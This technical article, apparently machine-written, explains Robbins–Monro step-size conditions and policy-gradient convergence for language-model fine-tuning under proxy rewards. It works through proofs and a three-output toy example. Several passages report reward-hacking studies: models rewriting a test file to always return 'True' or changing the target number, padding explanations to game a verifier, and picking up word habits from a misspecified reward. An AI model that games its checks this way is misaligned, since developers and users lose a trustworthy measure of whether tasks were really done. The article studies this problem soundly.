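# Step-size conditions and policy-gradient convergence when the training reward is only a proxy

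## Policy-gradient fine-tuning and its two objectives

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimiser shifts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward answers more probable. Developers repeat this over thousands of batches of prompts to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve models at mathematics and programming.

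Each update is based on a random sample of answers, so training is noisy and may never converge. Stochastic approximation, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions on the step sizes under which it converges. These conditions concern the reward the optimiser receives, which is usually a proxy because developers rarely have a formula for what they want from a model. A proof that training converges on the proxy therefore does not establish how well the model does what they want.

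### The policy and the gradient estimate

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model. The notation π_θ(y | x) means the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the output y in reply to the prompt x. The model generates its output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward normally arrives only when the output is complete, so *Back to Basics* (2024) proposed treating the whole output, rather than each token, as one action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the resulting problem as a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, produces one output and receives a reward, and the next prompt is independent of all three.

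The objective is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],

where the average runs over the training prompts and over outputs sampled from π_θ. Gradient ascent applies the update θ ← θ + α g, in which g is an estimate of the gradient ∇J(θ) and α is the step size, or learning rate.

Computing ∇J exactly would take a sum over every possible output, and there are far too many. Three lines of algebra turn the sum into an average that samples can estimate. For a fixed prompt, leaving x out of the notation:

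∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y)

= Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

= E[ r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ], with y sampled from π_θ.

The second line uses the chain rule, by which ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, and the third is the same sum written as an expectation. To estimate the gradient, one samples an output y, computes ∇log π_θ(y), which is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, and multiplies it by the reward. Statisticians call ∇log π_θ(y) the score function. The estimator is called REINFORCE, after an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random sampling equals ∇J, where J is the objective built from whichever reward the developers supplied.

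The reward enters this formula only as a number, so it doesn't have to be differentiable, and a pass-or-fail test works as well as a smooth score. The formula also weights each output by its probability. An output with probability 0.01 appears in about one sample in a hundred, and its reward has no effect on the sampled update until it appears.

In its bare form REINFORCE is very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no update ever pushes a sampled output down, and better outputs gain on worse ones only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because

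E[ ∇log π_θ(y) ] = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0,

and b times zero is zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the condition: given the prompt, b must be independent of the output whose reward it adjusts. When b is the expected reward for the prompt, the difference r(y) − b is the advantage of y. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

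Implementations have to estimate the expected reward for a prompt, often by sampling several outputs. A leave-one-out baseline gives each output the average reward of the others, which satisfies the condition. The plain group average violates it by including the output's own reward, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the gradient estimate by (G − 1)/G for a group of G outputs. With eight outputs, this is equivalent to reducing the step size by one eighth.

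### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs. Because the policy changes between steps, PPO applies a correction using the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. A token's gradient is zero if this ratio is above a narrow band around 1 and the advantage is positive, or below the band and the advantage is negative. A second network, trained to predict the reward, supplies the baseline.

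Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipped ratio but drops the second network. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the gradient.

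A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting far enough to exploit weaknesses in the reward. Many developers of reasoning models now switch it off, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which is separate from the survey of the same name.

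### Where training rewards come from

For open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, developers have annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that returns a single number. The standard Bradley–Terry form sets the probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88 for the higher-scoring output. Since only differences matter, the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. This does not harm training, because a constant added to every reward for that prompt acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient.

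The harm arises because a single fitted number leaves information out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as a lossy compression of many human standards into one scale, on which traits that tended to accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, score highly by themselves. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge makes feedback cheaper, but the reward then inherits the judge's biases.

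For programming tasks, developers can run the model's code against unit tests, but a test suite covers only finitely many cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the data behind one coding model and found that 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the real fix on a case mentioned in the task description. For mathematics, developers often compare the final answer with a known one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that these checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the answer's format, so a lucky guess may earn full reward and a correct solution none.

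Each of these rewards is therefore a proxy. How much that matters depends on the kind of error. A noisy score can still be right on average for every output, whereas a misspecified reward gives some outputs an average score that differs systematically from what they deserve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild case of misspecification in a released product. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and an internal audit traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward tended to favour outputs with such words over outputs to the same problem without them. The habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. This is the company's own reconstruction after the fact, but it shows that even a small systematic preference in a reward can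 noticeably change a model's outputs.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) study a much cruder exploit in *Countdown-Code*. The task is to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The training reward is 1 if the test file reports success. A second score, not used in training, measures whether the expression solves the original puzzle. The model can get the training reward without solving the puzzle by rewriting the test so that it always returns "True", or by changing the target to an easy number.

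Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned the exploit, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned it on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 1.2% that passed by cheating, which the filter could not detect because it relied on the same test. After reinforcement learning, one of the models exploited the test on 96.3% of problems, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero throughout. These are small models with an unusually open loophole, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often larger systems cheat. The experiment is useful because both scores are exact, which leaves no dispute about which outputs were exploits.

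### Proxy objective and true objective

Let r_T(x, y) be the true reward, the score that expresses what the developers want, and r_P(x, y) the proxy reward, the score that they use in training. Each has an expected value under the policy:

J_P(θ) = E[ r_P(x, y) ] and J_T(θ) = E[ r_T(x, y) ].

These are the proxy objective and the true objective. Both averages run over the same prompts and the same outputs. The reward error of an output is δ(x, y) = r_P(x, y) − r_T(x, y), so a positive δ means that the proxy overrates the output, and J_P − J_T is the average reward error under the current policy. That average can change during training even if neither reward function does, because the policy changes which outputs it covers. (The literature does not agree on the sign: the "proxy gap" of Wang and colleagues is true reward minus proxy reward.)

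Usually only J_P can be measured during a run. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where both objectives can be measured. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule allows or blocks a request by citing the features of the request that determine the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. One of their proxies checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Under this proxy the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. After 150 steps, the proxy objective was 0.940 on unseen rules, while the true objective had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two control runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838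 and 0.905. In all ten replication runs, training on the proxy lowered the true reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, although the size of the loss did not replicate.

### Three meanings of "convergence"

Khalifa and colleagues describe models that "converge to nearly 100% reward hacking rate". The phrase is accurate, and it shows that a training run can converge without producing the intended behavior. People who say that a run has converged may mean any of three things.

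They may mean that the parameters have settled, with further updates hardly changing the policy and the gradient of J_P close to zero. The classical step-size conditions are relevant to this claim. A flat reward curve is weak evidence for it, since the curve also flattens when the steps become tiny.

Or they may mean that the run has found the policy with the highest J_P. This is a stronger claim, because the gradient can be zero or nearly zero at policies that are far from the best. Shang and colleagues note that J_P is non-concave even for very simple policies, so a point with zero gradient is not guaranteed to be the global maximum.

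The claim that matters to a user is that the resulting policy is good, meaning that J_T is high. This does not follow from either of the other two claims. The update formula contains r_P and the model's own probabilities but not r_T, so any argument from success on J_P to success on J_T needs a premise about the reward error. In the Countdown-Code run with the 96.3% exploit rate, the policy came close to the maximum test reward but solved almost none of the puzzles.

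### A three-output example

A toy case with one prompt and three possible outputs lets us quantify all three claims. The outputs are a weak answer that neither helps nor harms, a correct answer, and an exploit that does harm but receives the highest proxy reward.

| Output | True reward r_T | Proxy reward r_P | Reward error δ | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
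| Correct answer | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.39 |
| Exploit | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |

At the start, the proxy objective is J_P = 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.322, and the true objective is J_T = 0.39 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.38. The numbers are invented, but the 1% exploit probability is of the same order as the share of cheating solutions in the Countdown-Code fine-tuning data.

The policy is a softmax policy. It has one adjustable score, or logit, z_y for each output, and the probability of an output is proportional to exp(z_y). Logits of 4.09, 3.66 and 0 give the initial probabilities in the table. In a real language model the outputs share parameters, so that raising the probability of one answer also moves similar answers, and the toy case leaves this out. What it offers in return is a gradient that fits on one line. With separate logits, the REINFORCE formula reduces to

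∂J_P/∂z_y = π(y) × (r_P(y) − J_P),

the probability of the output times its advantage under the proxy. Putting r_T and J_T in place of r_P and J_P gives the gradient of the true objective, which a run on the proxy never computes.

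## What the Robbins–Monro conditions require and prove

Number the updates of a policy-gradient run n = 1, 2, 3, … and let the step size change from one update to the next. The run is then the recursion

θ_{n+1} = θ_n + α_n g_n, with g_n = ∇J(θ_n) + w_n.

Here w_n is the sampling noise, the difference between the estimated gradient and the exact one, and J is normally the proxy objective J_P.

The Robbins–Monro conditions are two statements about the step sizes:

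Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞.

The Robbins–Monro conditions require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1/n meet both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Step sizes of 1/n^a also meet both whenever 1/2 < a ≤ 1. Constant step sizes violate the second condition, and step sizes of 1/n² violate the first.

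### The original theorem

The conditions come from Robbins and Monro (1951). *A Stochastic Approximation Method* describes an experimenter who sets a level x, observes a noisy response, and looks for the level at which the average response equals a target. One application is finding the dose at which a given fraction of subjects respond, using only yes-or-no data. If the fraction is one half, the experimenter lowers the dose by α_n/2 after each response and raises it by the same amount when a subject doesn't respond. Gradient ascent is the same procedure with the gradient as the average response and zero as the target.

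Robbins and Monro stated their first condition as Σ α_n/(α_1 + … + α_{n−1}) = ∞, which is equivalent to Σ α_n = ∞ by a classical theorem on series. They proved that the iterate's average squared distance from the target level tends to zero. This implies convergence in probability, meaning that at any late time the iterate is probably close. Almost sure convergence is stronger because it means that, with probability one, a single run approaches the limit and stays near it.

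Robbins and Monro's theorem covered one dimension and responses that never exceed a fixed size. They called their restrictions severe and did not know whether a bound on the variance could replace the bound on the responses. Later theorems make this replacement, extend the result to many dimensions and give almost sure convergence.

### The other assumptions

The two sums constrain only the steps, and a convergence theorem also needs assumptions about the noise and the objective.

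The noise must average to zero given everything that happened before the update: E[w_n | past] = 0. REINFORCE satisfies this condition for the objective defined by the training reward. A persistent error in the gradient estimate, such as one caused by a misspecified reward, is a bias and does not average out.

The variance of the noise must also be bounded, E[‖w_n‖² | past] ≤ σ². Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, let this bound grow in proportion to 1 + ‖∇J(θ_n)‖², so the estimates may be noisier where the objective is steep. They assume the step sizes are fixed in advance. A rule that shrinks the step whenever the current sample is large could break the argument, since α_n w_n might no longer average to zero even if w_n does.

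Next, the gradient must be Lipschitz, which limits how fast it changes: for some constant L,

‖∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Gradient ascent on J(θ) = −θ⁴/4 can diverge even when the step sizes satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions, because the gradient, −θ³, gets steeper without limit. Step sizes of 0.1/n satisfy both conditions. With these steps, no noise and a starting point of θ = 10, the first update subtracts 0.1 × 1,000 and lands at −90. The second adds 0.05 × 729,000 and lands at 36,360. Each overshoot increases the next gradient by more than the shrinking step sizes can offset, so the iterates keep moving further from the objective's only peak, at zero.

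Many proofs also assume bounded iterates, meaning that the parameters stay within a finite region during the run. This can be a problem for a softmax policy, because the probability of one output reaches 1 only in the limit as its logit grows infinitely far above the others. Other proofs instead assume that J has an upper bound, which it does whenever the reward has one.

### What each condition does on a simple objective

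The objective J(θ) = −θ²/2 has its maximum at θ = 0 and gradient −θ, so the recursion becomes

θ_{n+1} = (1 − α_n) θ_n + α_n w_n.

Suppose there is no noise and the steps are 1/(n+1)², whose sum is finite. Each update multiplies θ by 1 − 1/(n+1)², and after N updates the product of these factors is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which tends to 1/2. The run therefore never gets more than halfway to the optimum, however many updates it makes, and the gradient at the halfway point is still half its original size.

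MIT OpenCourseWare slides on gradient methods call Σ α_n = ∞ the "infinite travel condition." The lecture notes *Stochastic approximation* (IIT Madras, 2025) give the general reason for it. If every update direction has length at most C, the parameters can move at most C Σ α_n from their starting point, so if the sum is finite, they cannot reach an optimum farther away than that.

Now add independent noise with variance 1 and hold the step size at a constant α. The variance v of θ settles where an update leaves it unchanged:

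v = (1 − α)² v + α², so v = α/(2 − α).

For α = 0.1, the variance is about 0.053, which is a standard deviation of 0.23. The parameter quickly gets near the optimum and then fluctuates around it indefinitely. With a smaller constant step, it fluctuates less but takes longer to get there.

With steps of 1/n, the first update replaces the starting value with w_1, and θ_{n+1} is the average of the first n noise terms, which has variance 1/n. The sample mean is therefore a stochastic approximation algorithm, and it converges by the law of large numbers.

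The sample mean is a favourable case because the scale of its steps suits the curvature of the objective. Steps of 0.1/n satisfy the same two conditions, but without noise the distance to the optimum shrinks only as n^(−0.1). After a million updates about 24% of the original distance remains, and halving that remainder takes roughly a thousand times as many updates. Syring and Martin (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization for Numerical Evaluation of Imprecise Probabilities*, warn that the leading constant can have a surprisingly strong effect on speed. With steps of c/n on this objective, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n only if c exceeds 1/2. Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, worked out more generally how to choose the steps so that the error shrinks at the right rate.

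### The proof for nonconvex objectives

The quadratic has one stationary point, and the gradient always points towards it. A language model's objective has neither property. The standard proof for such objectives tracks the value J(θ_n) instead of the distance to an optimum. The version below assumes that J has an upper bound J*.

It starts from the Lipschitz condition. If the gradient cannot change too quickly, the objective cannot fall far below its straight-line approximation, so for any change z in the parameters,

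J(θ + z) ≥ J(θ) + z·∇J(θ) − (L/2)‖z‖².

Setting z = α_n(∇J(θ_n) + w_n) and averaging over the noise removes the term in which w_n appears by itself, because the noise has mean zero. The squared term leaves the variance behind:

E[J(θ_{n+1}) | past] ≥ J(θ_n) + α_n‖∇J(θ_n)‖² − (L/2)α_n²(‖∇J(θ_n)‖² + σ²).

Once α_n is at most 1/L, the squared-gradient term with α_n² cancels no more than half of the one with α_n. The expected gain from an update is then at least

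(α_n/2)‖∇J(θ_n)‖² − (L/2)σ²α_n².

The gain from following the gradient is proportional to α_n and the loss from noise is proportional to α_n², so the gain eventually outweighs the loss as the steps shrink. Under the second Robbins–Monro condition, the total loss from noise over an infinite run is finite.

The next ingredient is a lemma that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. It concerns nonnegative random quantities Z_n that satisfy

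E[Z_{n+1} | past] ≤ (1 + β_n)Z_n + ξ_n − ζ_n,

where β_n, ξ_n and ζ_n are also nonnegative. As Syring and Martin state it, if Σβ_n and Σξ_n are finite, then with probability one Z_n converges and Σζ_n is finite. Here Z_n is the remaining height J* − J(θ_n), β_n is zero, ξ_n is the noise loss (L/2)σ²α_n², and ζ_n is the gain (α_n/2)‖∇J(θ_n)‖².

In this case the lemma has a short proof. Let W_n be the sum of Z_n, all future noise losses, and all gains so far. The inequality implies that the expected value of W_{n+1}, given the past, is at most W_n. Such a sequence is called a supermartingale, and a nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability one. The future losses tend to zero because their sum is finite. The accumulated gains never decrease and never exceed W_n, so they converge too. Z_n equals W_n minus these two terms, so it also converges.

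The height J(θ_n) thus settles at some value, and

Σ α_n‖∇J(θ_n)‖² < ∞.

Under the first condition, the step sizes sum to infinity. If the gradient's norm stayed above some ε > 0 from some point on, the sum of step sizes times squared gradient norms would be at least ε² times an infinite sum. But that sum is finite, so the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

The proof must still rule out a gradient that repeatedly approaches zero and then grows again. By the Lipschitz condition, the parameters must move at least ε/(2L) for the gradient's norm to rise from ε/2 to ε. Late in the run, noise contributes almost nothing to this move, because Σ α_n w_n converges when the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The move must therefore come from the gradient terms, which requires the step sizes during the rise to sum to at least some fixed amount. The squared gradient norm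 is at least ε²/4 during the rise, so each rise adds at least a fixed amount to Σ α_n‖∇J(θ_n)‖², which is already known to be finite. Only finitely many such rises can occur, so ∇J(θ_n) tends to zero.

Proofs of this kind relied on the upper bound J*. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Poljak and Tsypkin had proved only that, under similar conditions, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Gaivoronski later proved that the gradient converges to zero, but also assumed that it is bounded. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis removed the assumptions that the objective, the gradient and the iterates are bounded. They divided the run into periods of small and large gradient, and showed that late in the run every large-gradient period improves the objective by a fixed amount that outweighs the noise.

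### The ODE method

A second line of proof treats the noisy run as an approximation to a smooth path. Dividing the recursion by α_n gives

(θ_{n+1} − θ_n)/α_n = ∇J(θ_n) + w_n.

Without the noise, this is Euler's method for solving the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dθ/dt = ∇J(θ), with α_n as the time step. The elapsed time at θ_n is therefore the sum of the previous step sizes, t_n = α_1 + … + α_{n−1}. Plotting each θ_n at time t_n and joining the points gives a jagged path that can be compared with the exact solution of the ODE.

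Over a window of fixed length on this clock, the noise displaces the path by a sum of terms α_k w_k. The variance of that sum is at most σ² times the sum of the α_k² in the window, which tends to zero as the window moves later. The Euler error also vanishes as the steps shrink. So the path follows the ODE more and more closely over any fixed length of time, and because the steps sum to infinity, the elapsed time on this clock grows without bound.

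The sum of the step sizes, which serves as elapsed time along the averaged path, can grow very slowly. With steps of 1/n, it reaches about 14.4 after a million updates, and increasing it by one more takes about 2.7 times as many updates in total. With a constant step of 0.1, it reaches 14.4 after 144 updates. Two runs with the same number of updates but different step sizes can therefore end at very different points along the same path.

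Ljung introduced the ODE method in 1977, and Kushner and Clark developed it in a book the following year. Borkar extended it to asynchronous algorithms, which update only some components of the parameters at a time. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) uses dynamical systems theory to describe where the iterates can end up. A run's limit set contains every point that the run approaches arbitrarily closely infinitely often. For a bounded run, this set is connected and internally chain transitive, which means that one can get from any point in the set to any other, or back to the same point, by following the ODE within the set for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between stretches.

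For gradient ascent, this leaves only stationary points, because J increases along every other solution of the ODE and arbitrarily small jumps cannot undo the increase. (The argument does not cover pathological objectives whose values at stationary points fill a whole interval.) Other update directions may not lead to a stationary point. For example, if the average direction at the point (x, y) is (−y, x), which is zero only at the origin, the solutions of the ODE are circles around the origin. Steps of 1/n satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. With these steps and no noise, an iterate that starts away from the origin stays bounded, since its distance from the origin less than doubles over the entire run, but it circles the origin forever and never converges.

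The method's advantage is that it applies to updates that are not the gradient of any objective. But Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that it requires separate verification that the iterates stay bounded or keep returning to a bounded region, and that the average direction must be a function of the current parameters. The second requirement is a problem for methods that rescale each component of the gradient according to the history of the run.

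### The exact conclusion

The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, stated here for maximisation, requires a Lipschitz gradient, noise with mean zero and bounded variance given the past (in the relaxed sense above), and step sizes that satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. Under these hypotheses, with probability one, either J(θ_n) tends to infinity, or J(θ_n) converges to a finite value and ∇J(θ_n) tends to zero. Every limit point of the iterates is a stationary point.

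A bounded reward rules out the first alternative, so the gradient tends to zero. The theorem does not guarantee an optimum, and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expects policy-gradient algorithms to reach a local stationary point at best.

The parameters need not settle at a single point. If the maxima form a ridge, the gradient can shrink to zero while the parameters keep drifting along the ridge, ever more slowly. *Convergence and Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Search* (Tadić, 2009) proves that bounded runs do not drift this way if the objective satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat the objective can be near a given value a. When J(θ) is close to a, |J(θ) − a| must be at most a constant times ‖∇J(θ)‖^μ, for some μ greater than 1 and at most 2. Every analytic function (one that equals its power series around each point) satisfies this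 inequality. The result does not cover runs whose parameters go off to infinity, as the logits do in the simplest softmax problems.

### Why square-summability is sufficient but not necessary

The second Robbins–Monro condition keeps the accumulated effect of the noise finite, but there are other ways to control the noise. On the quadratic objective with unit noise, steps of 1/√n violate the condition because their squares, 1/n, have an infinite sum. The variance of θ_n still falls roughly as 1/(2√n), to about 0.005 after 10,000 updates. If the noise is Gaussian or bounded, the probability of a deviation larger than any fixed size falls fast enough that the run also converges almost surely.

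Whether convergence requires square-summable steps depends on the type of noise, and a bound on the variance alone is not enough to drop the condition. For example, suppose the steps α_n are at most 1 and the noise w_n is +1/α_n or −1/α_n, each with probability α_n²/2, and zero otherwise. The noise has variance 1 at every update, and each nonzero value shifts the parameter by a full unit. The expected number of these shifts is Σ α_n². If this sum is infinite and the noise terms are independent, infinitely many shifts occur with probability one, and the run cannot converge.

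Such enormous jumps cannot occur with separate logits and rewards between 0 and 1, as in the proxy column of the three-output example, because the REINFORCE estimate of the policy gradient then has length at most √2.

Tadić's theorem requires only that the steps tend to zero and have an infinite sum, with a separate condition on the weighted sums of the noise. But when the noise comes from a Markov process (one whose next state depends on the past only through the present state), he proves convergence for steps of 1/n^a with a above 3/4, a narrower range than the Robbins–Monro conditions allow. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) modifies the lemma to allow terms ξ_n whose squares have a finite sum even if the terms themselves do not, and adds an assumption about the increments of the process.

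Averaging the iterates also removes noise. On the quadratic objective with constant step α, summing the updates shows that the average of the first N iterates equals the average of the noise terms minus (θ_{N+1} − θ_1)/(αN). Both parts tend to zero, so the average converges to the optimum even though the parameter itself keeps fluctuating around it. This result depends on the gradient being linear. On other objectives, the average under a constant step can settle slightly away from the optimum.

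### A bound for constant steps and finite runs

Every real run ends after finitely many updates, so neither infinite sum describes it directly. The proof above also yields a statement about finite runs. Let the step size be a constant η no greater than 1/L, and number the updates from 0 to T − 1. Rearranging the expected gain gives

(η/2) E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ E[J(θ_{t+1})] − E[J(θ_t)] + (L/2)η²σ².

Adding these inequalities over all T updates cancels the intermediate values of J, leaving a total improvement of at most J* − J_0, where J_0 is the starting value. Division by ηT/2 then gives

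(1/T) Σ E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2(J* − J_0)/(ηT) + ηLσ².

The left side is the average squared gradient over the run. It is also the expected squared gradient at an iterate chosen at random from the run, though not necessarily at the last one. The first term on the right shrinks as the total step length ηT grows. The second is a noise floor that does not depend on T. On the quadratic with η = 0.1 and unit noise, the floor is 0.1 and the actual squared gradient settles at 0.053, so here the bound is within a factor of two.

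For a planned number of updates T, the step size that minimises the bound is √(2(J* − J_0)/(TLσ²)), provided this is at most 1/L. The bound then falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the typical length of the gradient takes about sixteen times as many updates. Unlike vanishing steps, constant steps are also useful for tracking an optimum that moves over time, as Krishnamurthy notes.

In the three-output example, J* is 1 and J_0 is 0.322. L can be set to 1/2 because the second derivative of J_P along any unit direction u in logit space has absolute value at most 1/2. This derivative is the average of (r_P(y) − J_P)(u_y − ū)², where ū is the average of u under the policy. The expected squared length of the REINFORCE estimate is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared output probabilities, so σ² = 2/3 is large enough for three outputs. With η = 0.1 and one sampled output per update, the bound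 after 10,000 updates is 0.0014 + 0.0333, or about 0.035. This is only about half the squared gradient at the start, which is 0.072. A step size of 0.02 lowers the bound to 0.013.

Even a much smaller gradient would not show that the policy has a high reward. If the policy gave the weak answer with probability 0.998 and each of the other two with probability 0.001, the squared gradient would be about 0.000005, but the proxy objective would be only 0.0018 out of a possible 1.

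## From stationary points to optimal policies

Suppose now that the training reward is the intended one. The proxy and true objectives are then the same, so we can write r for the reward and J for the objective. In the three-output example, this means training on the true rewards, which are 0 for the weak answer, 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the exploit.

Even in this favourable case, stochastic approximation theorems show only that the gradient tends to zero. Since about 2019, researchers have proved stronger results by using the structure of softmax policies. Most of these results apply to models much simpler than a neural network.

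### Convergence to stationary points

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, show that policy gradient meets the classical hypotheses. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the score function ∇log π is bounded and Lipschitz in the parameters, and they derive from this that the gradient of J is Lipschitz. Their agent makes decisions indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, so cutting each simulation off at a fixed length would bias the gradient estimate. They instead draw the length at random from a geometric distribution, which makes the estimate unbiased and keeps its size bounded. Treating a whole answer as one action avoids this problem, since the reward arrives at once. With step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the parameters converge almost surely to the set of stationary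 points.

Their result on convergence speed does not require those conditions. For steps of 1/k^a with a between 0 and 1, they bound the number of updates needed before the expected squared gradient norm first falls to ε. The bound is proportional to ε^(−1/p), where p is the smaller of a and 1 − a. It is best at a = 1/2, but steps of 1/√k are not square-summable. At a = 0.9, which satisfies both conditions, p is 0.1, so halving the target gradient norm multiplies the bound by 4^10, or about a million.

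Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022), in *A General Sample Complexity Analysis of Vanilla Policy Gradient*, replace the bound on the variance with a weaker one, which they call the ABC assumption:

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(J* − J) + B‖∇J‖² + C.

Here g is the gradient estimate, J* is the highest attainable value of J, and A, B and C are nonnegative constants. Setting A = 0, B = 1 and C = σ² recovers bounded variance. The A term allows noisier estimates when the policy is far from the best one. By itself, this assumption leads only to stationary points. Under further assumptions, Yuan and colleagues also bound the regret, which is J* − J when the training reward is correct. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) report in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that this bound falls roughly as 1/t^(1/3) after t updates, with step sizes proportional to 1/t.

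### Why a small gradient says little about a softmax policy

With one prompt and a separate logit for each output, the squared length of the gradient is

‖∇J‖² = Σ_y π(y)² (r(y) − J)².

A nearly deterministic policy gives one output with probability close to 1, so J is almost equal to that output's reward and its term in the sum is small. The terms for the other outputs are also small because their probabilities are close to zero, even if their rewards are far from J. This holds whichever output the policy favours, so the policy at the end of the previous section, which almost always gave the weak answer, had a tiny gradient despite its low reward.

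The formula also shows that the gradient can be zero at finite logits only if all rewards are equal. All probabilities are positive there, so a zero gradient would require every reward to equal J. If the gradient tends to zero during a run with unequal rewards, some differences between logits must therefore tend to infinity. If no two rewards are equal, the policy approaches a deterministic one, but the stationary-point theorem does not determine which.

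The bad limits are hard to exclude by their curvature, because near a bad deterministic policy the curvature of J vanishes along with the gradient. Zhang and colleagues modify their algorithm to take a larger step at regular intervals, which helps it escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads upwards. They prove convergence to points where the gradient is small and J curves upwards only slightly, if at all, in any direction. Their proof requires the policy's Fisher information matrix, the average of the score function's outer product with itself, to be positive definite. A softmax policy with separate logits fails this requirement because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

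### Exact gradients

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent with exact gradients on a softmax policy with separate logits converges to an optimal policy. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves convergence to an optimal policy for a model of fine-tuning with a single prompt, in the limit of infinitely many samples, if the step size times the highest mean reward is less than 4. The three-output example gives the same constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant L of the gradient is 1/2, so an exact gradient step cannot lower J if the step size is below 2/L = 4.

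Since J never falls and cannot exceed the best reward r*, it converges. Suppose, for contradiction, that its limit is below r*. The best output y* has gradient component π(y*)(r* − J), which is positive, so its logit keeps rising, and one can show that it grows without bound. Outputs with rewards below the limit of J eventually have negative gradient components, so their logits fall from then on, and their probabilities become negligible compared with π(y*). All other outputs have rewards at or above the limit, and the reward of y* is strictly above it, so J must eventually exceed its own limit. This is impossible for a sequence that never decreases.

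Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate: the regret is at most a constant divided by the number of updates t. The main step uses only the best output's component of the gradient. The whole gradient is at least as long as this component, so

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(y*)(r* − J).

Write d_t for the regret after t updates and c for the lowest probability that the best output has during the run. An exact update with a step size α of at most 1/L raises J by at least (α/2)‖∇J‖². Combining the two inequalities gives

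d_{t+1} ≤ d_t − (α/2)c²d_t².

Taking reciprocals shows that 1/d_t grows by at least αc²/2 per update, so d_t is at most 2/(αc²t).

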